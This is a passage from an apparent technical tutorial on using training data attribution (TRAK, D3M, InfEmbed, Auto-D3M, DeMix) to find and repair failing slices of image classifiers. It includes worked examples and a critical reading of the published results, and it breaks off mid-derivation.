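The approach is accurate but takes a lot of compute. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images. At 17 seconds per network, this takes one graphics processor about 59 days. The same networks can be used for every test image, so scoring a whole slice takes almost no extra compute. On new random subsets, the linear predictions correlated with the actual margins at over 0.99.

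Ilyas and colleagues also used the scores to choose training images to remove. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the set) was enough to make retrained networks give the wrong answer. The largest positive scores tended to belong to similar images of the same class, and the most negative to similar images of other classes. So a waterbird on land should have negative scores from landbirds that look like it, including those that share its background.

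They fitted the margin instead of correctness, which discards the network's confidence and suits linear regression poorly. Their margin is the network's raw output for the correct class minus its highest raw output for any other class. With two classes, this equals the log-odds used here, but with more, the two differ slightly.

### TRAK, step by step

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimates similar scores from about a hundred networks. It treats each trained network as a logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of removing one example.

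It starts by *linearising* the network. Near its final parameters $\theta^*$, the margin on an example is approximately

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^*)+\nabla f(z;\theta^*)^\top(\theta-\theta^*)$$

This is a linear model whose input is the gradient $g=\nabla f(z;\theta^*)$ instead of the photograph. The usual classification loss, $-\log p$, equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the logistic regression loss. This equality holds for any number of classes because the margin $f$ compares the correct class with all others together.

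The gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. TRAK therefore *projects* it to $k$ numbers by multiplying it with a random matrix $\mathbf P$:

$$\phi(z)=\mathbf P^\top\nabla f(z;\theta^*)$$

Random projections approximately preserve the inner products between gradients, which the logistic regression depends on. Park and colleagues used 1,000 to 20,000 dimensions, depending on the dataset.

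The *score* from one network is then

$$\tau(z)_i=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of $z_i$. The structure is that of the influence function. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has only $k$ rows and $k$ columns. It sums the outer product of each training example's projected gradient with itself, and it stands in for the Hessian. The error term $1-p_i$ comes from the gradient of the training loss, since $\nabla\ell(z_i)=-(1-p_i)\nabla f(z_i)$, and the minus sign cancels the one in the influence function.

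A toy example shows what each part contributes. Each training image has a projected gradient with two entries, one for the bird and one for the background. The gradient is $(1,2)$ for the 95 images with the usual background and $(1,-2)$ for the 5 with the unusual one. The test image also has the unusual background, so its gradient is $(1,-2)$.

The plain inner product with the test gradient is −3 for a usual image and 5 for an unusual one. Including the inverse matrix, after adding 10 to each diagonal entry of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ to keep the inversion stable, changes these values to −0.0024 and 0.124. Each usual image now has very little effect because 94 others push the model in the same direction. If the network gives the usual images a probability of 0.95 and the unusual ones 0.6, the error terms are 0.05 and 0.4, and the final scores are about −0.0001 and 0.05. The unusual images clearly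 help, while the harm is spread thinly over all the usual ones.

Next, TRAK *averages over several networks*, each trained on a random subset of the data. Averaging smooths out differences caused by the random seed rather than the data. Training on subsets also handles near-copies better, for the reason given above for datamodels. TRAK averages the error terms and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages, mainly for numerical stability.

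The last step sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues found that this helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on two-class tasks. The D3M algorithm omits this step, which is probably better for a slice because a shortcut can come from many small effects that the step would erase.

Two details in the D3M papers can mislead someone implementing the formula. Both versions of the algorithm give the error term for the test example $z$, but TRAK's derivation has it for the training example $z_i$. An appendix to the published version, *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues), also puts a minus sign in front of the formula. With the definitions used here, that sign would reverse the scores, and the debugger would remove the most helpful images.

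### How accurate TRAK is

Park and colleagues measure accuracy with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They draw 100 random halves of the training set and train five networks on each. For each test image, they add up the scores of the training examples in each half and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the networks' average margins. The LDS is this correlation averaged over 2,000 test images. A value of 1 means that, for every image, the summed scores rank the 100 halves in the same order as the average margins do.

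With 100 networks and 4,000 dimensions, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 is 0.355. That looks low, partly because the networks' margins are noisy even after averaging five runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that such noise divides the measured (Pearson) correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $R$ is the number of runs per subset and $\lambda$ is now the ratio of the noise variance to the variance caused by the data. The paper estimates a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for the same type of network on CIFAR-10. With five runs, the divisor is 1.30, so TRAK's correlation with the noise-free margins would be roughly 0.46.

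Other methods that use few networks did much worse than TRAK in Park and colleagues' comparison. Over the training images with a nonzero datamodel score, TRAK's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the datamodel's, compared with 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn, which adds up products of gradients during training. Influence functions were at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues computed them only for the network's last layer. With more layers, the inversion diverged or ran out of memory.

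Retraining gives more direct evidence. Park and colleagues trained image-text models similar to CLIP, then retrained them without the 400 training pairs that TRAK scored highest for a given photograph and caption. The similarity between the photograph and the caption fell by 0.36, compared with only 0.11 when they removed the 400 most similar pairs instead.

These tests concern single test examples and, in the last case, strongly helpful training data. The training images that cause a failing slice may each have a weak effect, which is harder to estimate. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that linearisation and projection can both cause errors as large as the effects themselves. TRAK therefore does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples, but it still separates examples with a large influence from those with a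 small one. Their main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, which is rarely true of image networks.

### From one test image to a slice

Datamodels and TRAK both predict the margin on a test image as a sum of scores over the training examples. Averaging such predictions over a slice $T$ gives another sum of the same form:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\sum_{i\in D}\tau(z)_i=\sum_{i\in D}\tau(T)_i,\qquad \tau(T)_i=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\tau(z)_i$$

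A training example's score for the slice is the average of its scores for the test images in the slice, so computing it requires no further training. Averaging also reduces errors specific to individual images, but not errors that all images in the slice share.

The average should include the images the model gets right. Otherwise, the scores would partly reflect which images this particular network happened to miss.

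The slice score estimates an effect on the average margin, not on accuracy. Suppose a slice has two images with margins 3 and −0.5. Removing one training group might raise the first margin to 5 and leave the second unchanged, so the average rises by 1 and accuracy stays at 50%. Removing another group might raise only the second margin, to 0.5, so the average rises by 0.5 and accuracy goes to 100%.

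Using the loss as the target partly corrects this. A small change in the margin of $z$ changes the loss on $z$ by $-(1-p)$ times that amount, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class of $z$. An image with $p=0.99$ then gets a weight of 0.01, and one with $p=0.1$ gets a weight of 0.9. But the weight also stays high for badly misclassified images that may never become right. A linear function may also fit the loss less well than the margin, and Park and colleagues point out that a poor linear fit limits the accuracy of every method that adds up scores.

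### D3M's group alignment score

A classifier usually has several attribute groups, and a training image that hurts one can help another. Jain and colleagues want a score for the effect on the worst groups together. Using the loss of the single worst group would be unstable, because which group is worst can change once the data change. A smooth version of the maximum is

$$L_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\sum_{g}e^{\beta\ell_g}$$

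where $\ell_g$ is the average loss on attribute group $g$ in the validation set. Its derivative with respect to $\ell_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the sum, $e^{\beta\ell_g}/\sum_{g'}e^{\beta\ell_{g'}}$. D3M uses these shares as weights:

1. Train the classifier on all the data and measure $\ell_g$ for each attribute group in the validation set.
2. Compute TRAK scores for each validation example, and average them within each attribute group to get $\tau(g)_i$.
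3. Combine the averages into the group alignment score
$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g'}e^{\beta\ell_{g'}}}$$
4. Remove every training example with $A_i<0$ and retrain.

The rule in the last step follows from linearity. If the predicted performance is a sum of the $A_i$ over the examples kept, it is largest when the debugger keeps every example with a positive $A_i$ and removes every example with a negative one. Alternatively, the debugger can try removing several different numbers of examples and choose the number that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Jain and colleagues found that the rule tends to remove slightly too many examples.

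Take two attribute groups with losses 1.0 and 0.2, and let $\beta=1$. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1.22, so the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. A training example that scores −0.3 for the first group and +0.2 for the second gets

$$A_i=0.69\times(-0.3)+0.31\times0.2=-0.145$$

and D3M removes it. At $\beta=0$, all groups have equal weight and the score measures the effect on balanced performance. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, only the worst group counts. The following table applies all three settings to this example and to two others that hurt the first group less.

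| Scores for the two groups | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 and +0.2 | −0.05, remove | −0.145, remove | −0.3, remove |
| −0.1 and +0.2 | +0.05, keep | −0.007, remove | −0.1, remove |
| −0.05 and +0.2 | +0.075, keep | +0.028, keep | −0.05, remove |

A very large $\beta$ is a poor choice when several groups do badly, because the removals may help one while harming the others. Jain and colleagues use $\beta=1$ everywhere without tuning it, but its effect depends on the size of the losses. If an overconfident network has a loss of 5 on one group and 0.1 on the other, $\beta=1$ gives the worse group 99% of the weight, almost the same as an infinite $\beta$ would.

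The weights are also not updated as examples are removed, so they describe the classifier when the gap between the groups was at its largest. If a removal closed the gap, the recomputed weights would be nearly equal, and some of the removed examples would then have positive scores. Finally, the method adds up estimates made for single examples, and Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that such estimates can be inaccurate when a whole group is removed. D3M nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy over plain training on three image datasets and one text dataset.

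### Costs and settings

Computing TRAK scores requires training $M$ networks and, for each one, making one pass over the training and test data to compute gradients. D3M follows Park and colleagues in using 100 networks, each trained on half the data. For the small CIFAR-10 network that trains in 17 seconds, training all 100 takes under half an hour, compared with 59 days for the datamodel. Storage can also matter, since the projected gradients for 50,000 images at 20,000 dimensions take about 4 gigabytes per network.

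Several settings change the scores noticeably. Park and colleagues measured these LDS values on CIFAR-10, using 100 sets of network weights each time:

| Networks used | Dimensions $k$ | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, stopped after 1 epoch | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 100 runs, stopped after 10 epochs | 1,000 | 0.265 |
| 100 runs, 25 epochs | 1,000 | 0.308 |
| 5 runs, several checkpoints from each | 4,000 | 0.329 |
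| 10 runs, several checkpoints from each | 4,000 | 0.350 |
| 100 separate runs | 4,000 | 0.355 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Using checkpoints from 10 runs gives almost the same accuracy as using 100 separate runs, with a tenth of the training compute. Most of the gain from 0.308 to 0.355 probably comes from the larger projection.

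On a small dataset, the projection can't be that large. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and if $k$ exceeds that number, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has no inverse. The debugger must either choose a smaller $k$ or add a constant to the diagonal, as in the toy case above. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tries constants from 0.005 to 50 for nearly every method it compares.

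Each Waterbirds network trains on half the data, so it sees on average 28 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land. The scores therefore describe a classifier trained on even fewer of these images than the one being repaired, and they probably overstate each rare image's value in the full dataset. This bias is fairly harmless, since the debugger wants to keep those images anyway.

### Estimators after TRAK

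Newer work changes different parts of TRAK (2023). *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* learns how much each part of the network should count, whereas TRAK treats all parameters alike. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) selects training examples one after another instead of sorting them by separate scores, which could help when many examples overlap. Its removal test on CIFAR-10 takes out 500 training images at a time and measures the change in the margin. Its test images are ones the network classifies correctly, so the experiments don't test whether the method finds the causes of wrong answers, which is what a debugger needs.

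*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computes TRAK scores on untrained networks. The scores were still somewhat informative, and they improved as the number of networks grew. Skipping training greatly reduces the compute needed for attribution, but the result suggests that part of what TRAK measures comes from the network's architecture and the similarity of the images. That part can't reflect which shortcut the network learns in training.

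Vary and colleagues test EK-FAC (2023) and SOURCE (2024) as the main alternatives to TRAK. EK-FAC keeps the influence function and approximates the Hessian layer by layer, so it covers far more of the network than the last-layer version that did so badly against TRAK. SOURCE follows the effect of an example through several stages of training instead of relying only on the final weights. Averaging over networks also helps these methods. With ten networks, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.464 on the language model GPT-2 small.

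That number can't be compared with TRAK's 0.355 because the tasks and noise levels differ. Vary and colleagues estimate a noise ratio of 0.39 for the language model, about a ninth of the ratio for CIFAR-10. Even on the same classifier, a new method has to beat a well-tuned TRAK, because TRAK's LDS ranges from 0.100 to 0.355 across the settings in the table above. Jain and colleagues note that D3M works with any method that estimates the scores, so a debugger can replace TRAK with a better estimator and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

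## Grouping errors by the training data they depend on

Computing a slice score requires a slice, and the slice discovery methods covered so far find one without looking at the training data. Attribution scores can also be used to find slices. The scores form a table with a row for each test example and a column for each training example, so each row lists how much every training example helped or hurt one prediction. If two errors have nearly the same row, the scores trace them to the same training data, so they belong in the same slice even if the images look different.

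*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfEmbed, a method that builds slices this way. It aims for the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and it treats each error's row of influence scores as the reason.

### From influence scores to clusters

For a test example $z$, the row is

$$E(z)=\big[I(z_1,z),\dots,I(z_n,z)\big],\qquad I(z_i,z)=\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

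Apart from a factor of $1/n$, $I(z_i,z)$ estimates how much the loss on $z$ rises if the debugger removes $z_i$. As with the attribution scores above, a positive value means the training example helps.

For ImageNet, each row has more than a million entries, so InfEmbed clusters a short summary of the row instead. It approximates the inverse Hessian by $M\Lambda^{-1}M^\top$, where $\Lambda$ holds the $D$ largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the columns of $M$ hold the matching directions. An iterative procedure finds both from a few hundred Hessian-vector products. The *influence embedding* of an example is then

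$$\mu(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}M^\top\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

and the influence of $z_i$ on $z$ is approximately the inner product $\mu(z_i)^\top\mu(z)$. Wang and colleagues normally use 500 Hessian-vector products and 100 dimensions. The approximation keeps the directions with the highest curvature, which are those where the inverse Hessian is smallest, so it can miss effects along flatter directions.

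Wang and colleagues prove that similar embeddings imply similar rows:

$$\lVert E(z)-E(z')\rVert^2\le C\,\lVert\mu(z)-\mu(z')\rVert^2,\qquad C=\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\mu(z_i)\rVert^2$$

However, two errors can have the same row and distant embeddings if the embeddings differ only in a direction orthogonal to every training example's embedding. The clustering could then separate errors with the same cause.

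InfEmbed clusters the embeddings with K-means, which repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its examples. The clustering step takes almost no time. InfEmbed needs only the network under investigation, whereas D3M trains 100 networks to compute its scores.

The user has to choose $K$, however. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which groups errors by the human-readable concepts a model uses, notes that the number of slices strongly affects their quality and that people often set it by rule of thumb. InfEmbed-Rule, a variant by Wang and colleagues, instead has the user state what counts as a problem, such as accuracy of at most 40% on at least 25 examples. The algorithm starts with the whole test set. It returns any set that satisfies the rule, drops any set with fewer than 25 examples, and splits any other set into three clusters, repeating the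 procedure on each.

Suppose the algorithm first splits 1,000 images into clusters of 600, 300 and 100, with accuracies of 95%, 70% and 30%. It returns the cluster of 100 and splits the other two again. The accuracy on a returned slice probably underestimates the accuracy on similar images, because of the selection effect that Johnson and colleagues describe.

### Why the slices tend to share a label

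Wang and colleagues work out what makes two examples similar in the simplest case, in which only the last layer's gradients count and the Hessian plays no part. Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ the features that enter the last layer. The inner product of the two gradients is

$$\nabla\ell(z)^\top\nabla\ell(z')=(y-p)^\top(y'-p')\;\times\;x^\top x'$$

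The first factor compares the two label errors and the second compares the features.

Take two waterbirds that the classifier calls landbirds, giving the correct class probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. Their label errors are $(0.8,-0.8)$ and $(0.7,-0.7)$. If their features have an inner product of 0.5, the similarity is

$$(0.8\times0.7+0.8\times0.7)\times0.5=0.56$$

If the second bird is instead a landbird that the classifier misclassifies as a waterbird, with the same confidence and feature product, its label error is $(-0.7,0.7)$ and the similarity becomes −0.56.

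With two classes, the sign of the first factor depends only on whether the true labels agree. The second factor can't be negative in a ResNet, because its last-layer features are averages of non-negative numbers. So in this simplified version, two errors with different true labels never have a positive similarity. A single background shortcut makes a classifier fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, but the last-layer similarity separates these errors.

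With more classes, errors can be partly similar. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and a single wrong class the other 0.8, the label factor is 1.28 for two errors with the same true and predicted classes, 0.64 for two that share only the predicted class, and 0 for two that share neither.

Wang and colleagues count label agreement as an advantage, since Domino needs the exponent $\gamma$ to encourage it and InfEmbed needs no such setting. The drawback is that a slice may be little more than a cell of the confusion matrix. Among waterbirds misclassified as landbirds, the label factor is always positive and varies only with confidence, so the feature product, an ordinary measure of similarity, separates birds on land from, say, blurry photographs. Gradients from earlier layers can add information about how the network computed those features, but Wang and colleagues did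 not compare last-layer embeddings with deeper ones, so their results don't show how much.

### Slice opponents

Once InfEmbed has found a slice $T$, it can look for the training examples that hurt it most. It adds up the slice's embeddings and takes the $k$ training examples with the most negative values of

$$\mu(z_i)^\top\sum_{z\in T}\mu(z)$$

Wang and colleagues call these the *slice opponents* and treat them as the root cause of the errors. The score is the same as the slice score in the previous section, except that it uses the loss instead of the margin and a sum instead of an average.

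The last-layer formula also shows that hard training examples are more likely to become opponents than easy ones. Suppose the second example in the calculation above is a training landbird that the network classifies correctly with probability only 0.3. Its similarity to the misclassified waterbird is −0.56, which makes it an opponent. A landbird that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.99 has the label error $(-0.01,0.01)$ and a similarity of −0.008, so the hard landbird's score is 70 times as large in magnitude.

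A short list of opponents therefore favours training examples that are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. In this simplified calculation, if the 3,498 training landbirds on land in Waterbirds each scored −0.008, their scores would total about −28, the same as the total for 50 hard landbirds. A debugger who looked only at the top 50 would see half of the harm and miss the ordinary photographs that account for the other half. In the full method, the inverse Hessian changes these numbers.

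### How well InfEmbed finds known slices

On dcbench, the benchmark with planted slices, Wang and colleagues report the following values of precision-at-10:

| Data | Method | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy label slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
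| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed wins in eight of nine comparisons. Its lead is largest on rare slices in natural images and smallest on correlation slices in chest X-rays. These figures don't show whether it also beats MCSD. Yu and colleagues measured 52.5% for Domino on rare slices in images, well above both values for images here, so the two sets of experiments evidently differ.

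The second test was SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic pictures of squares, circles and other shapes in which the designers know every slice where the model fails. InfEmbed found 91% of these slices, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot. However, 15% of the slices InfEmbed returned matched no real one, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced both SpotCheck and PlaneSpot in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, and they report 88% found and 2% false for PlaneSpot. Wang and colleagues ran a subset of the benchmark, with four variable features instead of six to eight, but their rates for the other three competitors are identical to those of Plumb and colleagues, so they probably copied them. Wang and colleagues give an uncertainty of 9 points for InfEmbed's 91%, which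 is larger than its lead.

SpotCheck is also an easy test. When Plumb and colleagues moved from its synthetic shapes to COCO photographs, PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 88% to 48%, even though they had relaxed the criteria for a match. They create every failure in SpotCheck by mislabelling training images, so the benchmark does not test for shortcuts that models can learn from correctly labelled images.

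In InfEmbed's favour, the choice of clustering algorithm mattered little. Replacing K-means with two other algorithms gave discovery rates of 92% and 89%.

### Slices of ImageNet without a known answer

Wang and colleagues also applied InfEmbed-Rule to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, without planting any slices. They required each slice to have at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy. The method returned 25 slices containing 954 images in total, with an overall accuracy of 34.9%, or about 620 errors. The paper gives the size of the test set as 5,000 images in one place and as 50 images for each of 1,000 classes in another. The second figure, 50,000 images, fits better because one slice consists mostly of sidewinders, and a set of 5,000 would contain only about five of them. With 50,000 test images, the slices cover about 4% of the network's errors.

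Many of the slices are confusions between similar classes, as expected from the last-layer formula. In the sidewinder slice, the network often predicts "horned viper", and the strongest opponents are images of horned vipers. A slice of wedding gowns that the network labels "groom" is more informative. Its opponents are images labeled "groom" that show both a groom and a gown, which suggests a co-occurrence that someone debugging the network could act on.

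The most surprising slice combines vine snakes and analog clocks. Its opponents come from several classes, but according to Wang and colleagues they all contain a clock hand, which resembles a snake. A method that groups images by class would not have joined these errors. However, this interpretation rests on a few displayed images, and the opponents in the ImageNet experiment are not training images. For simplicity, Wang and colleagues searched the test set instead, since it comes from the same distribution. These opponents can illustrate the kind of image that might do harm, but they can't have caused an error because the network never trained on them.

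Errors can also be grouped together without sharing anything a person can see. Wang and colleagues clustered a COVID-19 classifier's 107 chest X-ray test images into three groups. Two groups contained six and seven images, most of them false positives, and the researchers acknowledge that a layperson may struggle to tell the groups apart. Records of other diseases hinted at a difference, since half of the false positives in one group had SARS and none in the other did, but that half was only three patients.

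### A planted signal in bone X-rays

The most direct evidence on opponents comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues introduced the cause of the errors themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 to assign X-rays to one of five age groups, after adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image in the mid-puberty group. They left the test images unchanged. The network should learn to recognise mid-puberty by the added signal and then fail on mid-puberty test images, which lack it.

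In each of the three runs, one per signal, InfEmbed-Rule returned two slices, and the worse one consisted of mid-puberty images. About 80% of that slice's top 50 opponents were training images with the planted signal.

These opponents have the same true label as the errors they hurt. In the last-layer formula, the label factor is always positive for two examples with the same true label, so the images with the signal would count as helpful. Their negative scores must come from the inverse Hessian or from earlier layers. InfEmbed therefore detected something beyond class confusion here.

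It's harder to say whether it picked up the signal itself. Every mid-puberty training image carried the signal and no other image did, so the effect of the signal can't be separated from that of the class. Wang and colleagues counted opponents by their class label. A better test would put the signal on half of the mid-puberty images and check whether the opponents came mainly from that half. The slices are also small, since the test set has only 200 images, an average of 40 per age group.

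Wang and colleagues did not retrain any network without the opponents, in the main experiments or the appendices. Opponents can reveal the cause of a failure even when deleting them would not fix it. In the bone-age task, removing all the images with the signal would delete the mid-puberty class from the training set, and accuracy on the slice would presumably fall to zero. Removing only the top 50 would leave most of the class in place with the signal intact. The sensible repair is to add mid-puberty images without the signal or erase the signal from the existing ones.

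### Auto-D3M: pseudo-groups from the score matrix

Auto-D3M does retrain. Jain and colleagues designed it for the no-information setting. It uses TRAK scores to divide the validation examples into pseudo-groups and then runs D3M as if those were real attribute groups. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Stack the score vectors $\tau(z)$ of the class's validation examples into a matrix, with one row per validation example and one column per training example.
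2. Find the matrix's first principal component $v$, the direction in which the rows vary most.
3. Compute the projection $\tau(z)^\top v$ for each validation example and split the class into two pseudo-groups at a cutoff.
4. Apply D3M to the pseudo-groups.

Suppose there are only two training images, a waterbird on water and a landbird on land. Half of the validation waterbirds are on water and have the scores $(0.3,-0.1)$, and the other half are on land and have the scores $(0.1,-0.5)$. The two halves differ by $(0.2,0.4)$, so the first principal component is $(1,2)/\sqrt5$. The projections are 0.04 for the birds on water and −0.40 for the birds on land, so any cutoff between these values separates the birds by background without using background labels.

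The reasoning is that a coherent group on which the model fails tends to depend on different training examples from the rest of its class. Auto-D3M works within a class, so unlike InfEmbed it can't mistake a difference in true labels for a slice. It also uses the margin instead of the loss, so correctly classified examples have rows as large as those of errors and help define the split.

However, the split may have nothing to do with a failure. The largest variation within a class could be between close-ups and distant shots, both of which the classifier handles well. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Jain and colleagues inspected the components and chose the one that separated examples with and without negation words. The choice would be harder for someone who didn't already suspect negation.

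They also set the cutoff by hand, so that the worse-performing pseudo-group contains 35% of the class's validation examples, which can be far from the true share. If 6% of the blond validation images in CelebA-Blond show men, as in the training set, a pseudo-group of 35% can contain at most about 17% men. Auto-D3M still raised worst-group accuracy considerably on that task, so a pseudo-group can be useful without matching the real group. The training images that lower accuracy on blond men probably also lower it on some of the blond women in the pseudo-group.

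### The ImageNet study

Jain and colleagues then tried the approach on ImageNet. They computed scores for a held-out 10% of the training images, looked at the first principal component for seven classes, and attempted repairs on four. The images at the two extremes of the component differed in colour or in what else was in the picture.

They retrained in two ways. D3M used manual groups, for which a person assigned each validation image according to the difference that person had noticed. Auto-D3M used its pseudo-groups. The table gives the accuracy on the worse of the two manually defined groups in each class.

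| Class | Difference found | Plain training | Auto-D3M | D3M with manual groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | colour of the coat | 22.6% | 39.3% | 52.4% |
| Tench | person in the picture | 78.1% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Cauliflower | cooked or not | 63.6% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| Strawberry | on a plate or not | 35.6% | 50.5% | 51.9% |

The pseudo-groups worked almost as well as the manual ones for cauliflower and strawberry, but achieved little more than half of the gain for the red wolf.

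These numbers are rough, because each class has only 50 test images and the groups divide them further. One image accounts for at least two points, so the 1.9-point gain for the tench is less than a single image. People also chose the classes, described the differences and sorted the test images into groups. For the manual groups, Jain and colleagues used the validation set to find the best number of training images to remove, since the usual rule would have removed too many.

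Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.27 points, from 63.97% to 63.70%, or about 135 of the 50,000 test images. This largest drop came with the cauliflower repair, which gained at most eight correct predictions in that class's worse group. Part of the drop may be chance variation between training runs, but a repair aimed at one class can easily lose more correct predictions elsewhere than it gains.

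### Columns instead of rows

Each column of the same table of scores lists one training example's influence on every validation example. *DeMix* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses these columns to identify whether a training example has a wrong label, corrupted features or a spurious correlation.

Each kind of data problem tends to produce a different pattern of influence. In a case study on census records used to predict income, mislabelled examples worsened predictions on similar validation examples, while examples with corrupted features had influences near zero. For spurious correlations, Deng and colleagues flag training examples from rare groups, which had sharp positive influences on validation examples from the same group. The corresponding examples in Waterbirds would be the 56 waterbirds on land. DeMix gives such examples more weight in retraining. It also relabels mislabelled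 examples, at least in most classification tasks.

To learn the patterns, DeMix injects errors of known types into clean data, computes the columns and trains a classifier to predict the type. On CelebA hair colour, it identified the rare-group images with an F1 of 71.8%, compared with 56.0% for a baseline that clusters the columns with K-means. The baseline was probably at a disadvantage because it first discards examples that appear harmless, and rare-group images mostly help.

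Deng and colleagues also retrained models after the repairs, though not on CelebA. On the census data, accuracy was 85.8% with clean training data and 75.3% after they corrupted half of it. Repairing the data raised accuracy to 78.5% with the K-means baseline and 84.9% with DeMix. Deleting the examples that DeMix flagged, without repairing them, gave 82.9%, two points lower than repairing them. The errors were of the same types that the classifier had learned from. These are average accuracies, which would hardly change if the model still failed on a rare group.

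## Deciding what to remove in image classifiers

Tracing a slice to its training data does not settle what to do with that data. On the corrupted census records, Deng and colleagues gained two points more by repairing the flagged examples than by deleting them. For an image classifier, the options differ in the labels they need and in what they cost:

| Option | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
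| Remove the images with harmful scores | group labels on the validation set | about 100 extra training runs on half the data, and part of the training set |
| Remove a named subpopulation | the same, plus descriptive annotations on the training images | every image in the subpopulation, including harmless ones |
| Balance the attribute groups by subsampling | group labels on every training image | most of the majority images |
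| Reweight | group labels on every training image, or a guess at them | no data, but the network sees a few rare images over and over |
| Relabel | people who check the flagged images | their time, for no gain where the labels are right |
| Add data | new photographs or an image generator | the effort of collecting or generating them, and of finding out which kind is missing |

### The CelebA-Age experiment

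Jain and colleagues compared several of these options on one task. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, from random weights for up to five epochs. The training set was the 50,000 portraits of CelebA-Age, 40,000 of which show young women or old men. Plain training reached 56.7% accuracy on the worst attribute group.

They then used D3M to remove every image with a negative group alignment score, and retrained the classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6%. The table compares this result with other remedies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the four attribute groups.

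| Remedy | Images removed | Worst-group accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 0 | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| Subsampling to balance | about 30,000 | 68.5% | 77.6% |
| Removing five named subpopulations | not reported | 68.4% | not reported |
| Removing images with negative scores (D3M) | about 10,000 | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Reweighting the groups equally | 0 | 75.6% | 80.7% |

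Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points but slightly lowered balanced accuracy, so the other groups together lost about as much as the worst group gained. The remaining 20,000 images were probably too few for the network to learn to predict age well. D3M raised both worst-group and balanced accuracy.

D3M also did this without balancing the data. Even if all 10,000 removed images came from the two majority groups, 30,000 majority images would remain against 10,000 minority images, lowering the ratio only from 4:1 to 3:1. The removed images must therefore have been more harmful than the average majority image. Jain and colleagues checked this by removing the same number of majority images at random, which helped less.

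Reweighting, which draws each training batch so that all four groups appear equally often, did as well as D3M on the worst group and discarded no training images. Someone who already has group labels for all 50,000 training images therefore gains little from attribution on this task. D3M's advantage is that it needs group labels only for the much smaller validation set, but it requires training 100 networks, each on half the data, which takes about as much compute as 50 full training runs. That is a small amount of compute for a ResNet-18 trained for five epochs, but a large amount for a large model.

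### How many images to remove

Jain and colleagues tested how the result depends on the number of images removed. They removed training images in order, starting with the most negative score, and retrained at each size. Worst-group accuracy peaked slightly before they had removed every image with a negative score. This may be why they report two sizes for D3M's removal. In one place they write that it removes 10,000 images, and in another that it removes 2.4 times fewer than balancing, which would be 12,500. The smaller number could be the best size and the larger one the size that the rule chose, but they don't explain the difference.

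Zero isn't the right cutoff, though it would be if the scores were exact and their effects simply added up. One of several reasons, mentioned earlier, is that D3M keeps its group weights fixed while the worst group improves.

Noise in the scores also moves the best cutoff below zero. Suppose the true scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the estimates add independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best guess at the true score of an image with an estimate of $x$ is then

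$$\frac{x+1}{2}$$

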